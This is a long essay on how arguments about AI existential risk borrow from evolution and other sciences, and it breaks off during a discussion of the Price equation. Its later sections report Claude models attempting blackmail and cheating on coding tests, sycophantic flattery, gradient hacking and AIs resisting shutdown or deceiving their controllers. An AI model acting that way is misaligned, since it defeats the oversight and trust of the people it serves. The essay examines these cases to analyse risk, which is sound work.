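# Borrowed science in arguments about AI risk, and how well it survives expert review

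## How AI risk arguments borrow from other sciences, and how a borrowing can be checked

Arguments about AI risk are about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do very great harm, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Most of the systems in question do not exist yet, so people who argue about them, worried or not, draw on findings from other sciences, such as how animals evolved, how fast neurons fire and how economies grow. A borrowed claim is a statement that someone takes from another science and uses as a step in an argument about AI. Some borrowed claims are wrong by the standards of their own field, while others are correct but support the argument less than they seem to.

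### The case for catastrophe and the case against

In brief, people who worry about AI risk argue that companies will build AI systems that outdo people at the things that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. Some of these systems, they argue, will pursue goals that their developers and users did not intend, which the field calls misalignment. Because power helps with almost any goal, these systems will have reason to gain and keep it, and people will permanently lose control.

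Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, spelled this out in six premises about the years up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to do so.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power and do damage on the scale of a trillion dollars.
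5. This will grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
6. That would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability, conditional on the ones before it, and arrived at about 5% overall. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The borrowing occurs in the support for those six premises, not in the premises themselves. Carlsmith lists the brain's limits (about 20 watts of power, neurons that fire at most hundreds of times a second) as grounds for thinking that better minds are possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, borrow more heavily in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises three of their arguments. They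 argue from physics that silicon minds need not remain inferior to biological ones. They argue from evolution that training will produce strange goals, since humans crave ice cream and Doritos even though selection favoured survival and reproduction. And they compare chips with neurons to argue that machines could think thousands of times faster than people.

People who are unworried reply that engineers can test and correct AI systems as they develop them, that capability will probably grow gradually enough for this to work, and that a misaligned system might still lose because intelligence is not the same as power. They borrow from other sciences too. Kraus objects that no engineer oversaw evolution and paused it to check how it was going. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that training is more like learning in a human brain than like evolution,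 and that people raised to think lending at interest is immoral do reliably come to think so. Other optimists argue that AI will lack animals' drives because those drives came from evolution, whereas engineers design AI. Both sides also borrow from economics, using its work on trade, growth and rational choice.

Speakers often leave much of this reasoning unstated. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI risk. They extracted 1,943 conclusions, each supported by a median of five premises, and 76% of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. On existential risk, claims about present facts accounted for only 19% of the root disagreements, although they made up 39% of the premises. Causal claims accounted for 40% of the root disagreements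 and forecasts for 26%. People argue more loosely on podcasts than in writing, so the share of unstated premises may be high. Still, the pattern fits how AI risk arguments tend to borrow from other sciences. Few people dispute that natural selection favoured reproduction, but applying this fact to AI also requires the causal claim that training works like natural selection, and speakers left about a third of their causal claims unstated.

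### Five uses of a borrowed claim

| Use | Example | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy | Selection favoured reproduction and people ended up craving ice cream, so training may also produce goals nobody chose. | The two cases differ in a way that matters to the conclusion. |
| Existence proof | The brain thinks on about 20 watts, so some physical system can. | Possible does not mean likely, or soon, or within reach of present methods. |
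| Physical bound | Erasing one bit of information releases a minimum of heat (the Landauer limit), so ordinary computers have an efficiency ceiling. | The bound does not bind: the ceiling is too far off to matter. |
| Theorem | An agent that does not maximise expected utility is open to sure losses, so a capable AI will maximise it. | Real systems do not meet an assumption, or the result is weaker than the conclusion. |
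| Forecasting model | In some growth models, automated research makes world output grow by 30% a year or more. | The model fits the data badly, or the future falls outside the range where it fitted. |

The same fact can be used in several ways. The brain's 20 watts is an existence proof in an argument that intelligence can run on little power, and evidence about a bound in an argument that the brain is already close to the best that physics allows. An objection that defeats one of these arguments may not affect the other.

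Analogies cause the most trouble, because similarities are easy to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of the argument: two things are alike in known respects and one has a further feature, so the other has it too. Counting similarities does not tell a good analogy from a bad one. For example, "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments, but this is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments gather in groups as swans do. The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a better condition, under which an analogy fails once someone shows that even one property or cause essential in the source is missing from the target. Irrelevant differences do not weaken the analogy, however many there are.

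It also matters how much the analogy is meant to prove. Darwin used the breeding of domestic animals and plants to show that natural selection was worth investigating, and claimed only a very slight probability for it on those grounds. Carlsmith treats a popular comparison with chimpanzees similarly. According to this comparison, humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so people should be careful about building something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith calls this "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. More importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people will control many aspects of how they build AI. Given these objections, the comparison is still a reason for caution but a poor basis for estimating a probability.

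A theorem can be soundly proved and still not support the conclusion drawn from it in an argument about AI risk. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a result by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues, who aimed to show that most reward functions (rules that score an agent's behaviour) in some sense favour keeping options open, and so favour power. Thorstad objects that the case for catastrophe needs far more than this. Even if power would help with many goals, it is a stronger claim that many agents would pursue it, and stronger still that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but concern for other people and the rule of law would keep Thorstad from robbing a bank even with a guaranteed getaway. The theorem does not settle whether AI systems will have competing concerns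 of that kind.

A forecasting model is judged by how well it explains the data, whereas an analogy is judged by how closely its source resembles its target. The differences between AI and the steam engine therefore count against a growth model only if they show up in the data.

### The audit and the removal test

An audit of a borrowed claim has four steps.

1. Write the argument out as numbered premises, including the unstated ones.
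2. Find out what specialists in the source field say about the borrowed premise.
3. Take the borrowed claim out and ask whether the conclusion still follows from what is left. This is the removal test.
4. Ask whether direct evidence from AI systems now answers the question better.

An invented argument shows how this goes. Someone predicts that an AI system in charge of a warehouse will hoard spare parts:

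1. Squirrels bury more nuts than they eat, because a shortage in winter kills them and a surplus costs them little.
2. The warehouse system loses 100 points whenever it lacks a part that someone needs, and 1 point for each unused spare.
3. Anything that adjusts its behaviour to penalties as lopsided as these will overstock.
4. So the system will overstock.

A zoologist might object that squirrels bury extra nuts because other animals steal some of them. Removing the squirrels takes away an illustration of the general claim about lopsided penalties, but arithmetic still supports that claim. A spare lowers the system's score by about 1 point and saves 100 points if someone needs it, so keeping one raises the expected score whenever the chance of needing it is above roughly 1 in 100. The system will still overstock, provided it responds to its score, so the false claim about squirrels was a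 harmless mistake.

A weaker version of the argument is that squirrels hoard and the warehouse system looks after a store as a squirrel does, so the system will hoard. This version depends entirely on the comparison with squirrels, and its conclusion can be wrong even if the zoology is correct. If the system loses 100 points for every surplus part and 1 for every shortage, it will keep the shelves nearly bare. A year of the system's orders would be better evidence than either the squirrels or the arithmetic of the penalties, at least until somebody changes those penalties.

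Real arguments also contain premises that are true but unnecessary to the conclusion. Koçak and colleagues analyze a claim by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Perpetual motion is impossible, but physics doesn't establish that the two are alike. Without the physics, the argument is about software: nobody has kept a complex program free of bugs indefinitely, a system that modifies itself can store parts of its code elsewhere, and an existential failure allows no second try. Whether or not that argument is good, it doesn't depend on thermodynamics. Carlsmith removed some borrowed theory in advance by setting out to avoid reliance on models of "utility function maximization", so a critic who refutes those models still has to address the six premises.

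Yu and Zenker (2022), in *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*, review five tests similar to the removal test. In each, the analyst supposes that one premise is false or in doubt and judges how much support the conclusion keeps. A wet swimsuit and plastered-down hair are separate reasons to think that a man has been swimming, so the argument can lose either one. But "his suit is wet" and "a wet suit means swimming" support the conclusion only together. Yu and Zenker object that these tests are less neutral than they look, because an analyst cannot say what support remains without first judging the remaining premises. The removal test has the same weakness. Two people can remove the same sentence and disagree about whether the conclusion survives because they already disagreed about the remaining premises. An analyst could also rescue almost any conclusion by inventing new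 unstated premises after the removal, which is why the test requires unstated premises to be written down first.

Planners use a related test. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* distinguishes load-bearing assumptions, on which a plan's success most depends, from vulnerable ones, which events could overturn. A plan for a romantic dinner depends on the guest being available, so that assumption is load-bearing. It may also be very vulnerable if the dinner is a first date, but it is probably solid if the dinner is for a spouse's birthday. A specialist's time is best spent checking borrowed claims that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

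The fourth step has grown in importance as AI systems have become available to study. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets Carlsmith's premises beside a list of related claims and adds a precondition, that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test models for this knowledge without drawing on biology. Barnett and colleagues go furthest in favouring such direct evidence. In a November 2025 essay, they wrote that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training data never covered, and rarely if ever catch a system plotting to kill everyone. They think this should outweigh any theoretical link between evolution and training. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers repeatedly trained these models until they sounded friendly, so the friendly talk is weak evidence of what goes on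 inside. A reader who commented on that November essay added that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are much more capable.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours in order to run medical trials. In a small experiment, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was no longer among the best, whether it would consider doing this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that a language model can understand the unstated limits of an instruction, which Russell's machine did not respect. It is much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do if it had a laboratory. Direct evidence can replace a borrowed claim only if the systems tested are similar enough to the systems the conclusion is about, and that similarity is itself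 an analogy that needs checking.

### What specialists cannot settle

Specialist checking, the review of a borrowed claim by people trained in its home field, is limited because the reviewers can also stray outside their expertise. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, counts people as experts in a field if they have enough of its evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Experts trespass when they pass judgment in a field where they lack the evidence or the skill. Ballantyne and Dunning (2018), in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, give the example of the chemist and Nobel laureate Linus Pauling, who championed the health benefits of vitamin C against the view of medical experts. An AI researcher who passes judgment on evolution risks trespassing, as does a biologist who passes judgment on AI.

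A borrowing is harder to check when it raises what Ballantyne calls a hybridized question, which needs evidence or skills from two or more fields. One example is what killed the dinosaurs, which takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography to answer. Another is whether AI training resembles natural selection. Barnett and colleagues say that selection can act only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, adjusts all of a network's numbers directly. A biologist can check the claim about genomes, and a machine learning researcher can check the claim about networks. Judging whether the difference changes what goals a system ends up with takes someone who knows both fields, or the two experts working together.

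Ballantyne sees two respectable options for most trespassers. They can learn the other field, as the philosopher Al Mele did with the neuroscience of free will, or they can stop giving confident answers to the hybridized question. Experts who choose the second option can still contribute by making conditional claims. A biologist could say that if training shapes a network's goals as indirectly as selection shapes an animal's, the goals may drift far from the target, and leave someone else to judge whether the condition holds. Ballantyne also allows that a mechanic with one reliable test for an engine fault may ignore a slower one. By the same reasoning, sufficiently good tests on AI systems would make the biologist unnecessary, though the dispute over friendly chatbots suggests that such tests are some way off.

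Some premises cannot be settled by any science. Carlsmith's sixth, that human disempowerment would be a catastrophe, depends partly on what is valuable, and Thorstad lists philosophical grounds on which people might deny it. Specialists also disagree about questions within their own fields. If a survey found biologists evenly divided on a claim, an AI researcher would have a reason to stop relying on it, but the survey wouldn't help them decide which side is right.

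## Evolution: do humans show that training produces the wrong goals?

The ice cream argument is the best-known use of biology in debates about AI risk. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares take people's cravings and use of contraception as a sign that training will give AI systems goals nobody intended.

### Sweet food, contraception and the sharp left turn

Soares gave the food version of the argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking. In the environment where humans evolved, a taste for sugary and fatty food led people to eat healthily. Then people invented Oreos and Doritos, and the same taste led them to eat badly. A small mismatch between what people pursued and what was good for them became a large one once they had better technology. The economist Robin Hanson lists more of the book's examples in his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), including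 sucralose, which satisfies a taste for sugar without supplying its energy.

Yudkowsky had put the point more abstractly in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect catastrophe. Developers can train a system very hard on an exact measure of success, he argues, without the system coming to represent that measure or to pursue it in new circumstances. He calls human evolution "the only case we know about". With its unstated premise added, the argument runs:

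1. Natural selection shaped humans for a single thing, genetic fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue genetic fitness. They pursue things that used to promote it, even where technology has broken the connection.
3. Training shapes the goals of an AI system in much the way that selection shaped human goals.
4. So a trained AI system will pursue things that merely went along with good scores in training, and once it is powerful enough it will pursue them at people's expense.

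*AGI Ruin* also gives a reason to expect training to produce the wrong goals that does not mention humans. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, so training corrects the belief. But a system whose goal matches the intended one only on the training tasks scores as well as one with the intended goal, so training does not correct the goal.

The "sharp left turn" is a separate claim, although writers often conflate the two. Soares introduced it in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that AI systems will at some point start to work well far outside their training domains, in ways that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees do not, but that their good behaviour will not carry over. The model is again human history. On Yudkowsky's account, people stayed roughly in line with genetic fitness for about 40,000 of 50,000 years, past the introduction of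 farming, and then departed from it in one fast burst of technology and culture.

The human-fitness analogy is about which goals a system ends up with, whereas the sharp left turn is about when those goals visibly differ from the intended ones. Someone could accept that training produces unintended goals and still expect the trouble to appear gradually, in systems weak enough to correct. If the sharp left turn is right, developers would see mostly good behaviour until shortly before it was too late to correct the system. Yudkowsky expects a sudden change because he thinks general intelligence has a fairly simple core that training can find, while good values have no such core. Others argue that good behaviour will carry over to new domains more easily than ability does. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes tried to reconcile the two positions in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), partly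 by asking how closely people will supervise the systems, and ended up mostly pessimistic.

### What fitness measures

In its simplest form, fitness is the number of offspring that an individual contributes to the next generation. If a moth has 300 offspring and 1% of them survive to breed, its fitness is 3. A gene variant, or allele, that raises survival to 1.33% gives its carriers a fitness of 4. Small differences like this compound quickly. If the two types start out equally common, the ratio of the fitter type to the other grows by a third each generation, so after seven generations the fitter type makes up almost 90% of the population.

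Genes also spread when their carriers help relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. Inclusive fitness counts this help. A genetics course page from Memorial University gives the formula as

W_i = a_i + Σ r_ij b_ij

where a_i is the individual's own reproductive success, b_ij is the benefit it gives to relative j, and r_ij is the share of alleles that the two have in common: one half for full siblings, one eighth for first cousins. An animal that gives up one offspring so that its sister can raise three more comes out ahead, since 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5.

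*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), by the writer Kaj Sotala, attacks the first premise with a worked example. A breeder who likes pale moths has 100 moths, whose colour is controlled by one gene with a light and a dark allele. The breeder lets the paler ones breed, and each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the gene.

| Genotype | Moths | Share allowed to breed | Breeders | Light alleles passed on | Dark alleles passed on |
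|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two light alleles | 36 | 100% | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 75% | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Two dark alleles | 16 | 50% | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

Every moth carries two copies of the gene, so the population began with 120 light alleles and 80 dark ones. The light alleles increased to 5,400, giving them a fitness of 5,400 / 120 = 45. The dark alleles increased to 2,600, giving them a fitness of 2,600 / 80 = 32.5. The light allele's frequency rose from 120 / 200 = 0.6 to 5,400 / 8,000 = 0.675. Average fitness is 40, and the light allele's frequency was multiplied by exactly the ratio of its fitness to that average, 45 / 40. If the new moths mate at random and the breeder's taste stays the same, average fitness then rises to about 41.9.

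The breeder wants pale moths, so it would be odd to say that the breeder is trying to produce fit ones, even though average fitness is going up. If the breeder had preferred dark moths and reversed the percentages, the same 100 moths would give the light allele a fitness of 30 and the dark allele 42.5. Average fitness would rise again, but the moths would get darker. The equations are the same if birds do the choosing. In English industrial towns, soot made dark peppered moths harder for birds to spot, so dark moths took over, and when the air cleared the pale ones came back. Sotala concludes that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time, while the target of selection is the trait itself, and that this target keeps changing.

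Selection doesn't reliably raise average fitness either. Sotala, who says he skimmed the two textbooks he worked from, takes an example from the one by Futuyma and Kirkpatrick. Some fruit bushes evolve trunks and kill their neighbours by shading them. The trunked plants spread until they shade one another, and each then puts so much energy into its trunk that it bears less fruit than the bushes did. In *The Nature of Natural Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Douglas Futuyma (2004) makes a related point about "survival of the fittest". There is not always a fittest type, because several can coexist, each better suited to a different food or habitat.

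Sotala also disputes the second premise. People limited their families long before modern contraception, and foragers often did so by infanticide. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have fewer of them than farmers, for whom children are workers. Selection gave people desires for sex, children and many other things, along with a way of weighing these desires against each other, which Sotala thinks people still use. In a 2022 survey he cites, only 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any. If humans have largely kept the desires that selection gave them, an AI system trained towards one constant goal might keep it even more reliably. Sotala offers this only as weak evidence and is wary of arguing from analogy at all.

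### Does the argument need a single target?

In a long reply under Sotala's post, a commenter accepts nearly all of the biology but keeps the analogy. The commenter agrees that "genetic fitness is the objective" is sloppy shorthand, and that selection favours different traits at different times. But reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives rewards, also favours different behaviours at different times. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, learned partly by playing against versions of itself. A tactic that beat weak versions would have earned rewards early on, then stopped earning them once opponents had learned to defend against it. Shifting pressures do not undermine the argument if the comparison between AlphaGo and evolution holds despite them.

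The reply also distinguishes the breeder from the birds. A breeder can choose a colour at random and then breed more moths of that colour. In the wild, dark moths spread because soot in their surroundings makes darkness help them survive and reproduce. The favoured colour changes, but selection continues to favour whatever helps moths survive and reproduce, so it is reasonable to say that selection is for survival and reproduction.

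The most important point in the reply is that the argument doesn't require humans to have new desires. Humans still have their old desires, but acting on them now has different consequences. Similarly, an AI system might have wanted something peculiar all along, and pleased people because they would otherwise have switched it off. Once people could no longer switch it off, the same desire would lead it to behave differently.

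Sotala answered by separating two versions of the argument. The weak version is that a drive, once formed, keeps operating when circumstances change, whatever it was originally for, so nobody should assume that a trained goal will keep having its intended effects. Sotala accepts this. The strong version is that human history gives us reason to expect behaviour to depart from the goal beyond recognition. Sotala rejects it, since most people still want children and people of the distant past would recognise most of what people want today. One respondent thinks the case for catastrophe only ever needed the weak version, because abstract drives such as curiosity and the fear of death do not prescribe particular actions and so can suddenly lead to very new ones. For example, people had always hated disease, but nobody eradicated one until the twentieth century. Sotala replied that ancient people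 would have cheered for the doctors if they had been told the story of smallpox.

Sotala's argument about how far goals drift is the more convincing one. The weak version shows that a trained goal can differ from its intended purpose, but not by how much. However, his optimistic inference has a gap. A breeder can directly see the trait that matters, the colour of the moth. Developers who want a system to have good values can see only its behaviour, and a system with other values may behave the same way while they are watching.

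Soares defends the analogy differently. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), he grants that evolution cannot want anything, so there is no fact about what it "really" wanted from humans. This does not reassure him, because an AI system might regard human wishes as equally open to interpretation. He may be right, but this is a new worry about AI systems, and the example of human evolution does not show that it is likely to come true.

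### Evolution set the rewards, and the brain did the learning

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, disputes the third premise, that training resembles selection. Selection shaped human minds only indirectly, through a genome that sets up a brain with learning rules and built-in rewards. The brain then learns from its own experience for a lifetime. David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated a simple version of this arrangement in 1991. Each simulated creature had one network that chose actions and another that evaluated how well the creature was doing. Genes fixed the evaluating network, and the creature learned to act in ways that this network rated highly. Creatures with a bad evaluating network got better and better at running towards predators, and selection could improve that network only through the deaths of such creatures.

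Pope concludes that ancestral and modern humans are two training runs on different data, so it is no surprise that they turned out differently. A child who grows up with ice cream has a new brain, which learns from ice cream. The argument from ice cream and contraception instead treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment, the period when people put a finished system to use. That would fit only if the same brain had been trained in one and then used in the other. Barnett and colleagues compare selection to training a program that itself trains a network. They argue that the network's quirks will be hard to predict from the outer program's objective, but that this is little evidence about a network that developers train directly.

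In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope applies the same idea to the speed of human progress. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. For most of the history of life, all of that learning was lost at death. Culture let humans pass some of it on. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives into the next generation, culture moves roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic change. Pope argues that humans shot ahead because nearly everything brains learned had previously been lost, and that AI developers have no comparable loss to fix. He thinks AI could still advance very fast by other routes, such as AI systems doing AI research or improving their own training data, but researchers can study those directly.

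Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this. In *AGI Ruin*, he predicts that readers will explain the analogy away by saying that gradient descent has "less of an information bottleneck" than selection. He answers that they are setting aside the one case in which an optimising process produced general intelligence, in favour of cases in which none did. This is a fair point about what the evidence covers, but it doesn't answer Pope's objection that the outcome in that one case has a known cause that is absent from AI training. If Pope is right, we can learn little about AI training from that case.

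Yudkowsky and Soares go further in the book's online supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025). They agree that the bottleneck matters but argue that AI is more dangerous without it. Everything natural selection built into humans had to fit in about 3 billion DNA bases, or 750 megabytes. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and with so little room for instructions, the simplest way to build a creature that looked friendly was to build one that was friendly. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of numbers and can store a vast range of conversational patterns, so it relies less on that shortcut. They conclude that it is less likely to produce real friendship.

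This may be right, but the argument now relies on a difference between evolution and training rather than a resemblance. It also relies on a claim about which solutions gradient descent tends to find, which people can test on neural networks. The supplement itself warns readers against general biological analogies. Pope's objection is also limited, because many people grew up without reliable contraception and started using it as adults. Their brains were still learning, as Pope would point out, but they already had the desires that contraception served. A change in the available options was enough to separate behaviour from fitness within a single life.

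### Are eight billion people a failure?

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell uses the analogy to argue the opposite. If success is measured by how many copies of human genes exist, humans are very successful, with a score that Cannell puts at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape. By this measure, it doesn't matter that individuals use condoms or don't think about their genes. Cannell also argues that if intelligence commonly broke the link with reproduction, there should be ruins left by other species that became intelligent and then stopped reproducing, and nobody has found any.

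A commenter writing as TekhneMakre objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, which can be very different from favouring large populations. Suppose carriers of some gene always leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but the gene also harms the whole population as it spreads, halving everyone's reproduction by the time everyone has it. Carriers are ahead at every stage, so the gene takes over. At the end, each animal leaves 1.1 × 0.5 = 55% as many offspring as its ancestors did before the gene appeared. A gene with the opposite effects would enlarge the population if it spread, but it would die out because its carriers would leave fewer offspring than non-carriers.

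The t allele in house mice is a real example of a gene that is good at spreading itself. A mouse with one t allele and one ordinary allele should pass each to half of its sperm or eggs, but according to Memorial University the t allele gets into 80 to 90% of them. Its frequency in wild populations is 40 to 70%, even though mice with two copies are sterile. Humans do badly by the standard of spreading their genes. The people with the most freedom to choose how many children to have tend to choose fewer, and they know they are doing so.

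TekhneMakre is right that selection within a species works on relative frequency. Cannell replied that the exact measure matters little, because humans are not a failure on any reasonable one. This is a strong argument against using human history as evidence for extinction in particular, since the human departure from fitness has so far had mild effects. Another participant pointed out that history so far fits the idea that selection was maximising DNA molecules just as well as the idea that it was maximising anything that works like DNA. If people one day replaced their bodies with computer simulations, they would score zero on the first measure and might score very high on the second.

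Cannell's optimism also depends on there being many AI systems, none of them dominant, whose errors largely cancel out. A species can flourish even if many of its members have no interest in children, because its success is an average over all of them. Cannell conceded that the comparison breaks down if a single AI system suddenly takes over the world. That would be like one medieval person gaining control of everything by magic, and Cannell gave only 50 to 90% odds that the resulting world would still do reasonably well by genetic fitness.

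### What people trained in evolution say

Two people with training in evolution have written about the comparison at length. Both were already interested in AI risk, so their views are not a representative sample of what biologists think. Neither uses human evolution to quantify the danger.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller describes genes as facing an alignment problem with the brains they build. In his account, animals act on a collection of specific adaptations, such as fears, appetites, mate preferences and parental feelings, rather than working out what would spread their genes, as "fitness maximisers" would. Miller doubts that a brain could maximise fitness directly, because the feedback arrives too late. Months or years pass between choosing a mate and seeing how the offspring fare, and many invertebrates die before their young hatch. His account supports the second premise,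 but his explanation for it may not apply to AI systems, which often get their scores within minutes.

Miller thinks that surviving animals are quite well aligned with their genes, but that evolution took quadrillions of failures to get there, which should make people cautious about expecting to succeed with AI in the first few attempts. A commenter made the good objection that evolution solves every problem by enormous trial and error, including problems an engineer would find easy, so the number of failures is not evidence of how hard the problem is.

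Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, accepts the human-fitness analogy in passing but is more interested in one for "gradient hacking", the idea that a model, or part of it, might influence its own training to avoid being changed. Elmore compares this with genes like the mouse t allele, which spread by getting around the fair division of alleles while harming the animal that carries them. Most genes cannot do this for long, largely because sexual reproduction reshuffles them every generation. A gene that is likely to be separated from the genes that help it spread this way does best by contributing to a healthy animal. As Elmore notes, gradient descent has no counterpart to this shuffling, so the biology suggests something to look for in AI systems but not how common it will be.

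Genes that profit at the organism's expense also matter to a philosophical question underlying the dispute, which is when it makes sense to describe an organism as pursuing fitness. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha argues that treating an organism as an agent with a goal is legitimate only if it has "unity of purpose", meaning that its evolved traits all work towards the same end. Such genes undermine that unity. Okasha is more sceptical of a second way of talking, in which natural selection itself is an agent that chooses among designs. The first premise of the AI argument, which casts selection as a trainer who wanted fitness, is an example of this second way of talking.

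### The argument without humans

*AGI Ruin* also gives an argument that does not rely on human evolution. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour on the training tasks, so training does not select between them. When circumstances change, these goals lead to different actions. This is enough to conclude that a trained system may end up with a goal nobody intended, so that conclusion passes the removal test.

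Without the example of human evolution, the argument's other premises don't support Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger conclusion that an AI system's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however its developers train it. Those premises don't establish how likely a bad goal is or how far it would be from the intended one. Human evolution was supposed to provide that evidence, but it is a single case, its mechanism differs from AI training in at least one important way, and Cannell can describe its outcome as a success. The conclusion also depends on the choice of analogy. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to their book, proposes that training a model for a task is closer to breeding animals than to natural selection, and breeders often get roughly what they select for.

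One way to choose between analogies is to see which of them predicts other facts about AI. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* collects some candidates. For example, attackers easily find new inputs that fool a model, which resembles an arms race between parasites and hosts. Such parallels might show that the comparison is useful, though collecting them after the fact is much easier than predicting them. In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, the sceptical character loses patience when she is promised empirical evidence but hears about inclusive genetic fitness again, and she asks for something about AI.

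### Evidence from trained models

The human case is no longer needed to show that training can produce the wrong goals. Researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game, with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It had learned a goal that coincided with the intended one during training. A critic can say that such a small network was too simple to understand what the coin was for, so larger models are the more interesting test.

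Yudkowsky and Soares offer six pieces of evidence from larger models, including Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail in tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks, and ChatGPT flattering its users after an update. They say the list fits a theory that AI systems have "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and flattery are all very human, and also rare in these systems. They are right that the list does not show alien motives. But the cheating, at least, is a problem whether or not the motives are alien, because developers did not want it and training failed to remove it.

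Cheating also differs from the human failures. Humans ended up wanting sugar and sex, which are proxies for fitness, and did not come to care about fitness itself. A model that cheats on a coding task gets the score without doing the work the score was meant to measure. Miller's point about late feedback might explain the difference. No early human could perceive inclusive fitness, whereas a language model can often work out what a test checks for. Cheating doesn't establish that a model wants a high score, since it may only be repeating tricks that were rewarded in training, and cheating is far less serious than seizing power. Still, *AGI Ruin* lists as a separate danger that a powerful system that cared about its reward signal could do best by deceiving or replacing the people who control it.

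Yudkowsky and Soares also point to jailbreaks, strange inputs that people design to get around a model's safety training. They treat models' often alien-looking responses to jailbreaks as a rough guide to how a smarter system would act in a new environment. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is no reason to expect the inputs a future system encounters to be chosen to trip it up. Attackers do choose inputs for that purpose, so jailbreaks are good evidence about misuse but weaker evidence about what a system would pursue when nobody is attacking it.

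## Evolution: will AI systems be shaped by natural selection?

The ice cream argument compares training with human evolution. A separate argument holds that AI systems will themselves evolve, because people copy some and abandon others, and that the systems that spread will tend to be selfish. The best-known version is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, is a machine learning researcher, not a biologist.

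### Lewontin's three conditions

Hendrycks borrows a definition from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, who reduced natural selection to three conditions:

1. Individuals in a population differ from one another.
2. Later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
3. Some kinds of individual leave more copies than others.

None of these conditions involves genes, so they can apply to things that are not alive. Hendrycks's example is web browsers. Google kept improving Chrome, users downloaded it and rivals imitated it, while Internet Explorer died out. He thinks AI systems will meet the conditions too. Companies, armies and private users want different things from AI, so there will be many different systems. Developers build new models by modifying old ones, or at least reuse the same designs and training data. People adopt some systems much more widely than others.

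The alarming part of the argument is that competition will spread dangerous traits. Suppose one company tells its AI system never to break the law, and another tells its system not to get caught. The second system has more options, so it will sometimes make more money, and other companies will copy it. A system that is hard to switch off will also tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off. Hendrycks expects competition to make companies hand more and more decisions to AI systems, with fewer and fewer checks, until human wishes have little effect on which systems spread. AI generations could also be very short, so this could happen quickly.

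Hendrycks calls an AI system "selfish" if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others, whatever it intends. In the same sense, lions are selfish when they kill cubs that other males have fathered, and cuckoos are selfish when they leave their eggs for other birds to raise, though neither animal intends to spread its genes. Hendrycks says that an AI system that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense. A combine harvester might be selfish by that standard too, so showing that an AI system is selfish falls far short of showing that it would seize power.

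Hendrycks supports the three conditions with the Price equation, a general formula for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If z is the trait and f is fitness, counted here in copies instead of offspring, then

change in average z = Cov(f / average f, z) + average of (z in copies − z in originals)

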